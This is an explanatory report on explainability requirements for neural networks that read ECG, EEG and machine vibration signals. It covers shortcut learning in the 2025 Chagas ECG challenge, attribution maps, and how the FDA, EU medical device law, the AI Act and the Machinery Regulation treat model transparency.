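# Explainability requirements for neural models in medical monitoring and industrial fault detection

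## Signals, neural models and kinds of explanation

In regulation, explainability is the degree to which someone can explain the logic behind a system's output to a person. It is hardest to achieve for neural networks, computer models with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Hospitals use them to read electrocardiograms (ECG), which trace the electrical activity of the heart, and electroencephalograms (EEG), which trace that of the brain. Factories use them on vibration and other sensor signals to find worn or damaged parts, often for predictive maintenance, which means scheduling repairs based on sensor data. In all these uses, the training procedure, rather than a person, finds the rule that separates sick from healthy or damaged from sound. A high test score shows only that the rule works on the test data.

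The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition in analysing physiological signals, shows how such a rule can go wrong. In 2025, teams had to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from ECGs. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova et al., 2025) describes the three public collections used for training. All 1,631 recordings in SaMi-Trop, from Brazil, came from patients with the disease. The roughly 21,800 recordings in PTB-XL, from Germany, all counted as negative because Chagas disease is not endemic in Europe. The third and largest collection, CODE-15%, was also Brazilian, with about 2% positives.

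Mains wiring adds a faint hum to ECG recordings, at 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country, according to *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices*. Germany's grid runs at 50 Hz and Brazil's at 60 Hz. In *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas*, Dupont and Povinelli gave a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, a single feature taken from those hum frequencies. It distinguished patients with Chagas disease from those without it better than chance. More sophisticated machine learning methods picked up the same features.

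Filtering out the hum leaves the other differences between the collections in place. In *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, Dong, Bao and colleagues trained a neural network on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL after removing frequencies above 45 Hz. A version trained only to classify patients as sick or healthy still overfitted quickly, which they attributed to hidden differences between the collections, probably in hardware or electrode placement. They then added a training step that discourages the network from encoding which collection a recording came from. In their own cross-validation, the new version scored 0.824 on the contest's measure, the share of all Chagas patients who rank in the model's top 5%. It scored 0.270 on the contest's hidden recordings, where both positives and negatives came from Brazil. Dong and colleagues list the link between disease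 and data source first among the likely causes of the drop, but the patients and ECG machines also changed, so that link may not explain all of it.

### What the signals record

An ECG records voltage differences between electrodes on the skin. A standard hospital recording has twelve channels, called leads, and lasts about ten seconds. The recordings in the contest's collections had 300 to 1,000 samples per second. Each heartbeat produces a sequence of named deflections, which Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, treat as the units a cardiologist reads: the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex, a sharp spike when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. Different diagnoses depend on different properties of these waves. Cardiologists recognise a thickened left ventricle chiefly by the voltage of the QRS complex, using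 thresholds that differ by sex. A wide QRS complex points to delayed conduction in the heart. *Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* (2020) explains that in atrial fibrillation, disorganised impulses overwhelm the regular ones that produce P waves, and the beats become irregular.

EEG voltages are far smaller, and the recording has no repeating beat to orient the reader. A common setup uses 19 scalp electrodes and 256 samples per second. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) reports this setup for SCORE-AI, a network that separates normal from abnormal EEGs. Neurologists looking for epilepsy search for spikes and sharp waves. *Deep learning in intracranial EEG for seizure detection* (Qamar, Lee and Abibullaev, 2025) gives durations of 20 to 70 milliseconds for spikes and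 70 to 200 milliseconds for sharp waves, so a spike spans about 5 to 18 samples at 256 samples per second. A seizure usually appears instead as a rhythmic discharge, a run of repeating waves that builds up over seconds, shifts in frequency and spreads to neighbouring electrodes. The same review, which concerns electrodes inside the skull, cites several studies in which expert labellers disagreed significantly, and a network trained on such labels inherits the disagreement.

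A vibration signal comes from an accelerometer, a sensor that an engineer fixes to the housing of a machine. Sampling rates are much higher, commonly ten thousand to several tens of thousands per second, because a small defect makes the metal ring at several thousand hertz. The best-known case is the rolling bearing, in which balls run between an inner ring on the shaft and a fixed outer ring. Each time a ball passes over a pit in one of the rings, it strikes a small blow. The rate of the blows follows from geometry. For a shaft turning $f_r$ times a second and a bearing with $n$ balls of diameter $d$ on a circle of diameter $D$, with contact angle $\varphi$, the two main bearing fault frequencies are

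$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right).$$

With nine balls, $d/D = 0.2$, a contact angle of zero and 30 turns per second, a pit in the outer ring produces 108 impacts per second and one in the inner ring 162. Slip between the parts shifts the actual rates slightly. Engineers usually look for these rates in the signal's envelope, the curve that tracks the strength of the ringing, because the ringing is at much higher frequencies. They can therefore calculate where evidence of a given fault should appear before looking at the data, which cardiologists and neurologists mostly cannot do.

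### From signal to alarm

A network receives each of these signals as a grid of numbers. Ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG, at 500 samples per second, gives 60,000 numbers. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built by hand a network small enough to follow from end to end, which distinguishes slow waves, at around 1 Hz, from faster ones, at around 4 Hz. It slides two filters along the signal, one that passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes only those above. It then sets negative values to zero and averages each filter's output over the whole recording. A slow wave gives a sizeable average for the first filter and almost zero for the second, and a fast wave does the reverse. The network chooses the class whose filter has the larger average.

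Practical networks have many such layers, and training sets the filters. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations, such as an early beat with no P wave before it. Besides these convolutional networks, Qamar and colleagues describe recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier in the signal, and transformers, which weigh each part of the signal against the others. Whatever the design, the last layer produces a score for each class.

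A monitor raises alarms by scoring one short window after another and comparing each score with a threshold. One seizure detector in the review by Wang and colleagues uses windows of 1.35 seconds and reaches a sensitivity of 98.9% with a false positive rate of 1.94%. If that rate applies to each window and the windows do not overlap, the detector would produce about 50 false alarms an hour unless a further rule, such as requiring several flagged windows in a row, filters them out. The threshold and any such rule can matter as much to the person at the bedside as the network does, but an explanation of the network's score does not cover them.

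### Artifacts, shortcuts and data leakage

An artifact is a part of the signal that comes from recording, equipment or processing rather than from the condition the model should detect. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) sorts ECG artifacts into four groups: slow baseline drift from breathing and electrode contact, mains interference, muscle activity, and sudden jumps when the patient moves. EEGs pick up blinks, swallowing, the heartbeat, mains hum and shifting electrodes. *Reducing the Complexity of Deep Learning Models for EEG Analysis on Wearable Devices* (2026) warns that these artifacts can mimic or hide the brain rhythms of interest. In a factory, the sensor's mounting and the motor's drive electronics produce comparable artifacts.

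A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Many artifacts are not shortcuts. Hum at 50 Hz, for example, would only be noise if it were equally common among sick and healthy patients. A shortcut can also be a real property of the process rather than an artifact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, mentions models that predicted product quality in sheet metal manufacturing from the speed of production, although the forces on the metal were what mattered.

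The survey distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. The link between hum and Chagas disease is of the second kind, since the disease does not affect electrical wiring and the link appeared only when the organisers combined a Brazilian collection of patients with a German collection of presumed non-patients. Networks readily learn such links because training rewards the right label regardless of how the network reaches it. They tend to rely on a misleading feature when it is simpler or less noisy than the relevant one. Hum is a steady tone at a known frequency, whereas the signs of Chagas disease in an ECG vary from patient to patient, and some infected patients have a normal ECG.

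Data leakage is a different fault that also makes test scores too high, because training and test data share information. In EEG work, this usually happens when researchers cut each person's recording into short segments and assign them at random to the two sets. The network can then identify the person and reproduce the diagnosis. The same can happen with machine data when segments from one damaged bearing end up in both sets. Keeping all segments from each person or bearing in one set prevents this, but the network can still rely on the hum, because recordings of new patients from the same German hospital contain the same 50 Hz signal. Only recordings whose source does not predict the diagnosis would reveal that reliance.

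### Explaining a model, and judging the explanation

An interpretable model is one whose steps a person can follow without a separate explanation method. The one-feature classifier of Dupont and Povinelli is interpretable because it multiplies a measure of hum by a weight, and any reader can see at once that it has nothing to do with the heart. They used this interpretability to clean their data. They trained small decision trees on one feature at a time, compared the errors on patients with the same label from different collections, and discarded every feature whose errors differed significantly between collections. Their final classifiers scored 0.091 and 0.150 in the contest. The winning team used a neural network and averaged 0.323 on the test sets, while random ranking would give about 0.05. Teams differ in too many ways for these scores to measure how much interpretability reduces performance,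 but the gap shows why developers are reluctant to give up networks. A simple model type does not guarantee interpretability either, since a tree with hundreds of branches over spectral features is no easier to follow than a network.

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is computed after training for a model that was not built to be understood. Most post-hoc explanations for signals are attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output. An attribution drawn as colour over the signal is called a heat map or saliency map. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it may not describe the model correctly.

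Faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging an explanation, and they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model actually uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what an expert expects to see. If a model detects Chagas disease from mains hum in the ECG, a heat map that marks the 50 Hz component is faithful but would look absurd to a cardiologist. A heat map that marks the QRS complex would be more harmful, because it would look sensible and give the cardiologist a false reason to trust the model. Expert approval of a heat map therefore measures plausibility, and faithfulness needs a separate test, ideally on a model whose workings the tester already knows.

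### Who needs the explanation

A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it relies on something it should not, so the explanation must be faithful to the model. Developers have thousands of recordings, access to the model and time. If they suspect that the model relies on hum in the recordings, they can filter it out and run the model again. They welcome explanations that look strange, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon.

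A regulator has to judge a whole product rather than a single output. It needs to know which patients or machines the product works for, how the manufacturer established this, and what happens outside those limits. A few heat maps add little to this assessment, particularly if the manufacturer chose them.

A nurse or maintenance engineer responding to a single alarm has perhaps a minute, cannot rerun anything, and often has information about the patient or machine that is not available to the model. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more of the correct alarms and reject more of the wrong ones. If it leads them to accept more of both, it worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

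Evidence that an explanation works for one of these uses is weak evidence that it works for the others. If researchers study heat maps for a month and discover that a model relies on hum as a shortcut, the heat maps were useful for debugging, but this does not show that a nurse would have noticed the shortcut or that the heat maps belong in an approval file.

### Why a waveform is harder to explain than a photograph

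When a heat map covers the ears of a dog in a photograph, the viewer recognises ears and can guess what the model responded to. A highlighted stretch of waveform seldom permits such a guess. If the highlight falls on a QRS complex, the model may have responded to its notched shape, its early timing, its height, or a hum that runs through the whole recording and happens to score highest there. These explanations would lead a cardiologist to quite different conclusions, but the heat map looks the same for all of them. Menadjiev and colleagues illustrate the problem with the statement "sample 137 was important", which gives a location without explaining what it means.

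The hand-built network of Kechris and colleagues illustrates the difficulty because it is known to use only frequency. Their heat map over time marks points at regular intervals along the wave, and a viewer could easily conclude that the peaks matter. When they computed the attribution over frequencies, it marked the 1 Hz component for the slow wave and the 4 Hz component for the fast one. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, found the same in a trained network that classified speakers by sex from voice recordings. The attribution over time was spread fairly evenly across the loud parts, while the attribution over frequency was concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz, a range typical of female voices, and on the overtones.

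Frequency maps do not suit every signal, however. An early heartbeat is defined by its timing, and a frequency map spreads it over the whole spectrum. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) argues that relying on either time or frequency alone can mislead. Its argument uses the uncertainty principle, which states that no signal can be tightly concentrated in both time and frequency. If a model's time and frequency heat maps are both tightly concentrated, they cannot be showing the same part of the signal. The paper reports such cases across several models and attribution methods. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, accordingly let the user choose among several representations that combine time and frequency.

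The other approach is to explain the model's output in the expert's vocabulary. Menadjiev and colleagues attribute an ECG model's output to named features such as the height of the R peak or the width of the QRS complex, which separates amplitude from duration. But someone has to list the features beforehand, and a list based on cardiology does not include mains hum. With every explanation, they also report a remainder, which contains whatever the listed features cannot reproduce. If a model relied on mains hum, the remainder would presumably be large, but it would not identify hum as the cause.

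## What medical device rules ask for

No general rule in US or EU device law requires a manufacturer to supply an attribution map or explain each output of a neural network. The nearest binding provision is Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that hospitals be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. The article does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Regulators write more explicitly about explaining a model's logic in their guidance, which shows how they interpret the law. Manufacturers may depart from that guidance if they comply with the law in another way.

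### The US exemption for decision support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic and treatment software as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the manufacturer must intend the software to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
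2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

A good explanation, which is relevant to the fourth criterion, cannot exempt software that reads waveforms from regulation. The software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, and it fails the first.

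The criteria are binding law, while the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets them. It describes a signal acquisition system as one that measures something inside, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, often continuously, and gives ECG leads with their electronics and software as an example. A pattern means "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal, which includes the ECG waveform and the QRS complex. Software that only derives a heart rate from the waveform therefore fails the first criterion, as does a neural network that detects arrhythmias.

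A more cautious output does not stop a program from counting as a medical device. Two of the FDA's examples concern programs that read five successive intervals between heartbeats, stored in a patient's record by a portable ECG monitor. One program diagnoses atrial fibrillation, while the other only flags a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. Both are devices because five successive intervals are enough to form a pattern. Taking the waveform from another company's FDA-cleared monitor does not exempt a program either.

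The exemption depends heavily on whether a professional or the software interprets the waveform. If a cardiologist's report mentions signs of atrial fibrillation, that statement is medical information, and software that uses it to list treatment options is not a device, provided it meets the other criteria.

The same reasoning applies to EEG, although the guidance does not mention it. EEG electrodes attach to the body and record continuously for a medical purpose, and 256 samples per second from each of 19 electrodes are clearly repeated measurements. A network that detects seizures or labels a recording abnormal should therefore fail the first criterion, however well its outputs are explained. A program that matches a neurologist's written report of epileptic spikes to treatment guidelines could still qualify.

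Bedside alarms also fail the fourth criterion. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that triggered no alert, and it expects the bias to be worse under time pressure. One example is software that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates, which would not become exempt if a heat map were added to the alert.

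Although waveform developers cannot use the fourth criterion, it shows what the FDA thinks a clinician needs in order to judge a recommendation. The agency recommends that the manufacturer describe, in plain language:

- the inputs and the quality they must have;
- the general method, which could include its logic;
- the data behind it, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients;
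- the results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or variable.

For each patient, the software should also report problems such as missing or corrupted inputs. The list contains no attribution map.

One example comes close to requiring something like an attribution. In it, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, based on a patient's records. The software fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot tell which "key variables" influenced its recommendations, and partly because the manufacturer does not disclose how independent the development and validation data were or how the cases were distributed across sites.

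For a shortcut like the one in the Chagas data, information about the training cases would be more useful than a list of key variables. A cardiologist who learned that all of a model's positive training cases came from Brazil and all its negative cases from Germany would have reason to distrust it, even without seeing a heat map. A list of key variables would help only if it included the mains hum.

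### What the FDA recommends for regulated devices

Software that does not qualify for the exemption falls under the FDA's ordinary device rules. For some products, the manufacturer must submit evidence before selling them. In one common procedure, the 510(k) notification, the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device that uses AI can be equivalent to one that does not, if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. That comparison does not in itself require the manufacturer to explain how a network reached a given output.

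The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains recommendations on marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices. The agency issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025, marked it "not for implementation" and invited comments for 90 days. A final version would represent the agency's official thinking but would not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

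The draft covers devices from design through monitoring after sale, and the FDA expects many of its recommendations to be particularly relevant to neural networks. It treats data management, model development, performance validation and usability evaluation separately, and has an appendix on designing for transparency. It also recommends evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age.

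The separate headings are useful because one kind of check can catch a shortcut that another misses. A review of the training data could reveal that diagnosis and recording site are correlated. Validation on data from sites where this correlation doesn't hold would show how much accuracy the model loses. A usability evaluation tests whether clinicians understand what the device displays. A heat map that clinicians read as the designer intended could pass that evaluation and still misrepresent what the model uses.

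The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency define explainability in a third document, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in June 2024. They use "logic" for information about how a device reached a result, or about the basis for a decision, and "explainability" for how far that logic can be explained in a way people understand. Both are parts of transparency, the broader practice of communicating appropriate information about a device to the people concerned.

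The three regulators consider sharing a model's logic valuable when the information is available and easily understood. A heat map over an ECG is easy to produce, so it loosely meets the first condition, but it may well fail the second because a highlighted QRS complex can mean so many things. If nobody can state a network's logic simply, the principles allow the manufacturer to leave it out and communicate everything else.

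The rest of the regulators' list covers known biases, ways the device fails, confidence intervals for its outputs, groups missing from the training data, and situations where the inputs will differ from the development data. The regulators also suggest telling hospitals how to test a device locally before using it. A hospital whose ECG machines differ from those in the training data could learn more from such a test than from explanations of individual outputs. The principles are voluntary, and the regulators describe them as good practice.

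### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, two laws will apply to most neural networks that read ECGs and EEGs. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers the device as a whole, and the AI Act adds duties specific to AI. MDCG (2025) explains how the two laws fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member state representatives, issued this guidance, numbered MDCG 2025-6, jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, a similar body for the AI Act.

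The MDR does not explicitly address AI-specific risks, but its general duties cover much of what a hospital needs to know about a neural network. Manufacturers must give clear information about a device's purpose, operation and limitations, manage its risks throughout its life, and document how the software processes inputs and generates outputs. They must support their claims with clinical evidence from data that represents the intended use. They must also reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, taking users' knowledge into account.

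None of these duties requires an explanation of each output. A manufacturer can describe a network's layers accurately and still not know that the network responds to mains hum. The duty to provide representative clinical evidence is a better protection, but only if the manufacturer chooses test data in which recording conditions do not predict the diagnosis. The contest entry by Dong and colleagues showed that evidence that looks sufficient on one dataset may not hold on another.

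The MDR's risk classes also determine whether the AI Act's strictest product duties apply. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to check products. Notified bodies assess devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III, and software that informs diagnosis or monitors physiological processes is at least Class IIa. According to MDCG, devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house rules are not high-risk, because no notified body assesses them. A hospital that trained its own ECG network could therefore avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, although a shortcut in the network would pose the same risk to patients.

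### Interpreting outputs under the AI Act

*Article 13*, the AI Act's main provision on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission's consolidated text, July 2026). The provider is normally the manufacturer, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, typically the hospital. MDCG warns against equating the deployer with the MDR's "user", who may be an individual doctor or patient.

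The wording does not make clear whether interpreting an output requires knowing how the model produced it, though on the narrower reading it does not. Suppose a detector finds 95% of patients with atrial fibrillation and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. If 20 of every 1,000 patients screened have the condition, the detector correctly flags 19 of them and wrongly flags 49 patients without it, so only 28% of its alarms are correct. In a clinic where half the patients have the condition, 95% of its alarms are correct. A hospital that knows these figures can interpret an alarm sensibly without knowing which part of the waveform caused it.

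The list of what the instructions for use must contain supports this reading. The provider must always state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The provider must describe the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". This wording requires the provider to describe explanation functions where they exist, and it would be an odd way to require them in every system.

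There is a case for the broader reading. The design duty in the first paragraph of Article 13 has no such qualification. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a lack of transparency is also one of the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address. Moreover, accuracy figures will mislead a hospital if mains hum predicts the diagnosis in the test data but not in the hospital, and an explanation might reveal the problem. A court could accept these arguments and still not require an attribution map, since a manufacturer might instead use an interpretable model or show by experiment that hum does not affect the output.

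The MDCG document goes further than the text of the Act. It describes explainability as a binding obligation for high-risk medical devices and says that manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI. But it also states that its views are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. A manufacturer would be unwise to ignore the document, since its intended readers include notified bodies and authorities, but it cannot add a duty that the Act does not contain. It also does not specify how manufacturers should make the logic understandable.

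### Human oversight and automation bias

*Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires the provider to supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing its use, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account for correct interpretation. A heat map could be such a tool, but the article does not require the provider to create one.

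Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. A doctor can be aware of this tendency and still accept a wrong diagnosis from a machine, so the duty is modest. The article does not require the provider to measure whether clinicians reject more wrong outputs with the chosen display than without it. That measurement would be especially useful for heat maps, because a plausible heat map might make a wrong output more convincing.

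Under the MDR, manufacturers should first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information. MDCG repeats this order and treats human oversight as one possible risk control. A company that discovers that its network relies on mains hum should therefore correct the network if it can, rather than count on a warning or a coloured waveform to help doctors catch the errors.

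Other parts of the AI Act address that kind of fault more directly than Articles 13 and 14. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must examine them for biases likely to affect health and safety. A collection in which the recording site predicts the diagnosis could fall under that duty. Providers must also test the system against metrics they defined beforehand, and the system must log its operation automatically. These provisions give a notified body grounds to ask where the positive and negative recordings came from, though they don't require explanations of individual outputs.

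### Whether patients can demand an explanation

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which concerns uses such as employment and education. A person can ask the deployer for an explanation when such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Medical devices are high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I instead, so Article 86 does not cover an ordinary ECG or EEG device.

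Some devices may belong to both groups, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. MDCG states that Annex I alone should prevail for such a device, but it says this in answer to a question about which assessment procedure to follow. The European Union's 2026 regulation also settles only the procedure. Neither text expressly removes patients' right under Article 86, so a patient whom a triage device ranked too low might still be able to invoke that right.

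Even then, the deployer would have to explain only the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The patient would not be entitled to an attribution map. A hospital might answer that the software gave the patient a low priority, and that a nurse reviewed the score alongside the patient's symptoms and agreed. This would help a patient who wants to contest the decision, but it would not show whether the score was based on the heart's activity or on the wiring.

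Data protection law may also provide a right to explanation. A commentary by AlgoSoc treats Article 86 as secondary to a right that follows from Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision would normally fall outside that category if a cardiologist weighs the device's output against other findings, but it might not if a clinician approves every output without checking. In either case, the right concerns decisions about people and does not set design requirements for devices.

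### Dates and pending changes

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Standards could therefore settle in practice what "sufficiently transparent" means for an ECG network. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

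Many devices will remain outside these duties after August 2028, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A manufacturer that lawfully sells just one unit of a model in July 2028 can continue to sell the same design without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals if they count as such authorities. The exemption could also discourage a company from retraining an older network after finding that it relies on a shortcut, since retraining might count as a significant design change and bring the new duties into force.

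The AI Act's duties may be narrowed before they apply. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the European Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law such as the MDR already provides equivalent or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set the detailed rules, which could limit both Article 13 and Article 14. The MDR's duties on instructions and documentation could plausibly replace parts of Article 13. An equivalent for Article 14's provision on automation bias would be harder to find, because the MDR does not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

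In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. They do not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, so any equivalent duties have to come from the product law itself. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so Articles 13 and 14 remain on course to apply directly to medical devices in 2028. If lawmakers adopt the proposed move, an ECG manufacturer's duties on interpretable output and human oversight will depend on what the EU writes into device law.

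## What machinery rules ask for

EU machinery law deals with opaque models mainly through outside assessment and record-keeping, and contains very little about explaining them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It sets safety duties for products ranging from chainsaws and presses to software used to stop machines. One line requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to show their operators why they are about to act, but experts disagree about whether an ordinary trained neural network has such behaviour.

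### Two categories that need a notified body

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for the six categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I they must involve a notified body, the same kind of independent organisation that checks medical devices. Two of the six concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of that kind that are not sold separately, "in respect only of those systems". If a saw had such a system to stop it, the notified body would therefore examine only that system.

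Under this law, a safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A physical or digital part, including software, is a safety component if its maker designed or intended it for a safety function and sells it independently, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could run without it or with a normal part in its place.

The European Union gives its reasons for the two categories in the regulation's preamble. Self-evolving systems have characteristics "such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might make harm more likely and more severe. Opacity is thus a reason to bring in a second examiner, but the manufacturer does not have to reduce it. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk for the German machinery association VDMA, lists the manufacturer's three routes. The notified body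 can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine. As with medical devices, how much any of these routes reveals about a network depends on the test data.

The rules on AI-based safety systems may affect few products at first. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards bodies said that such systems did not appear to be in use in many machines.

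### Decision records, and the word "why"

The regulation's safety requirements are in Annex III, where Section 1.2.1, on control systems, begins with duties that apply to any technology. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A log must keep a record of each uploaded version of the safety software for five years. A network that missed a dangerous fault because it relied on a shortcut would arguably breach the duty on logic errors, but a manufacturer unaware of the shortcut would declare compliance in good faith.

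Control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must meet three further requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and they must allow people to correct the machine at all times. They must also enable "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" and keep that data for one year. The records exist only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the recording requirement gives an operator no right to see them.

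The regulation doesn't specify which data must be saved. A list of only stops and times would be of little use to an investigator. With the sensor signal, the network's score, the alarm threshold and the model version, the investigator could rerun the decision and compute any attribution afterwards, so the machine wouldn't need to store heat maps. If the model changes in use, the machine would also have to save the model's parameters at the time of the decision.

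Storage could limit what manufacturers keep. An accelerometer taking 20,000 two-byte samples a second produces about 1.3 terabytes a year. A manufacturer might store only the seconds around each stop, and would then have no record of a hazard that the network missed.

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt a self-evolving machine so that it explains its planned actions to operators in terms they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring explainability. It concerns machines that work alongside people, since the same sentence mentions responding to them through words, gestures and facial expressions. A robot arm that announces "moving left to fetch the next part" would probably comply, but most operators would make little sense of an attribution over a vibration signal.

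### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

A model that keeps adjusting its parameters on the factory floor clearly has self-evolving behaviour. But according to Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, the vast majority of deployed systems have parameters that the developer fixed before installation. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so the two categories in Part A could cover a handful of products or nearly every safety function built on machine learning, depending on whether the term includes models with fixed parameters.

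The narrow reading rests on recital 55 in the preamble, which exempts software from third-party assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and its makers programmed it "only to execute certain automated functions". Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, concludes that fully trained AI falls outside both categories. Zoder represented Austria in drafting the 2006 directive and now advises the country's metal technology industry association. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) appears to take the same view in slides for clients.

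Intertek defends the broad reading. It argues that the regulation applies to a system because of its capability, regardless of when it learned, since a frozen network's behaviour also emerged from data and can also be hard to predict. On this view, a frozen network that detects anomalies in factory equipment needs assessment by a notified body if it performs a safety function. Intertek cites "expert interpretations" without naming the experts, and it would gain business if the broad reading prevailed. Gorenflos López takes neither side, noting that Recital 55 describes two extremes with many possible gradations between them.

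The narrow reading fits the wording better. Every machine learning model learns before sale, so if that learning were enough, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after sale.

The law's purpose supports the broad reading, since a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on data as one that keeps learning. The exclusion in recital 55 also has two conditions joined by "and". A frozen network may be incapable of learning, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. Some cases fall between frozen and learning networks. For example, if a manufacturer retrains its model every month and sends the new version to all its customers, the machine's behaviour evolves even though the model never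 changes itself.

Annex III uses the same term for the one-year decision records and the duty to communicate "why". If the narrow reading is correct, a frozen network that protects workers is exempt from both of these requirements as well as from notified body involvement.

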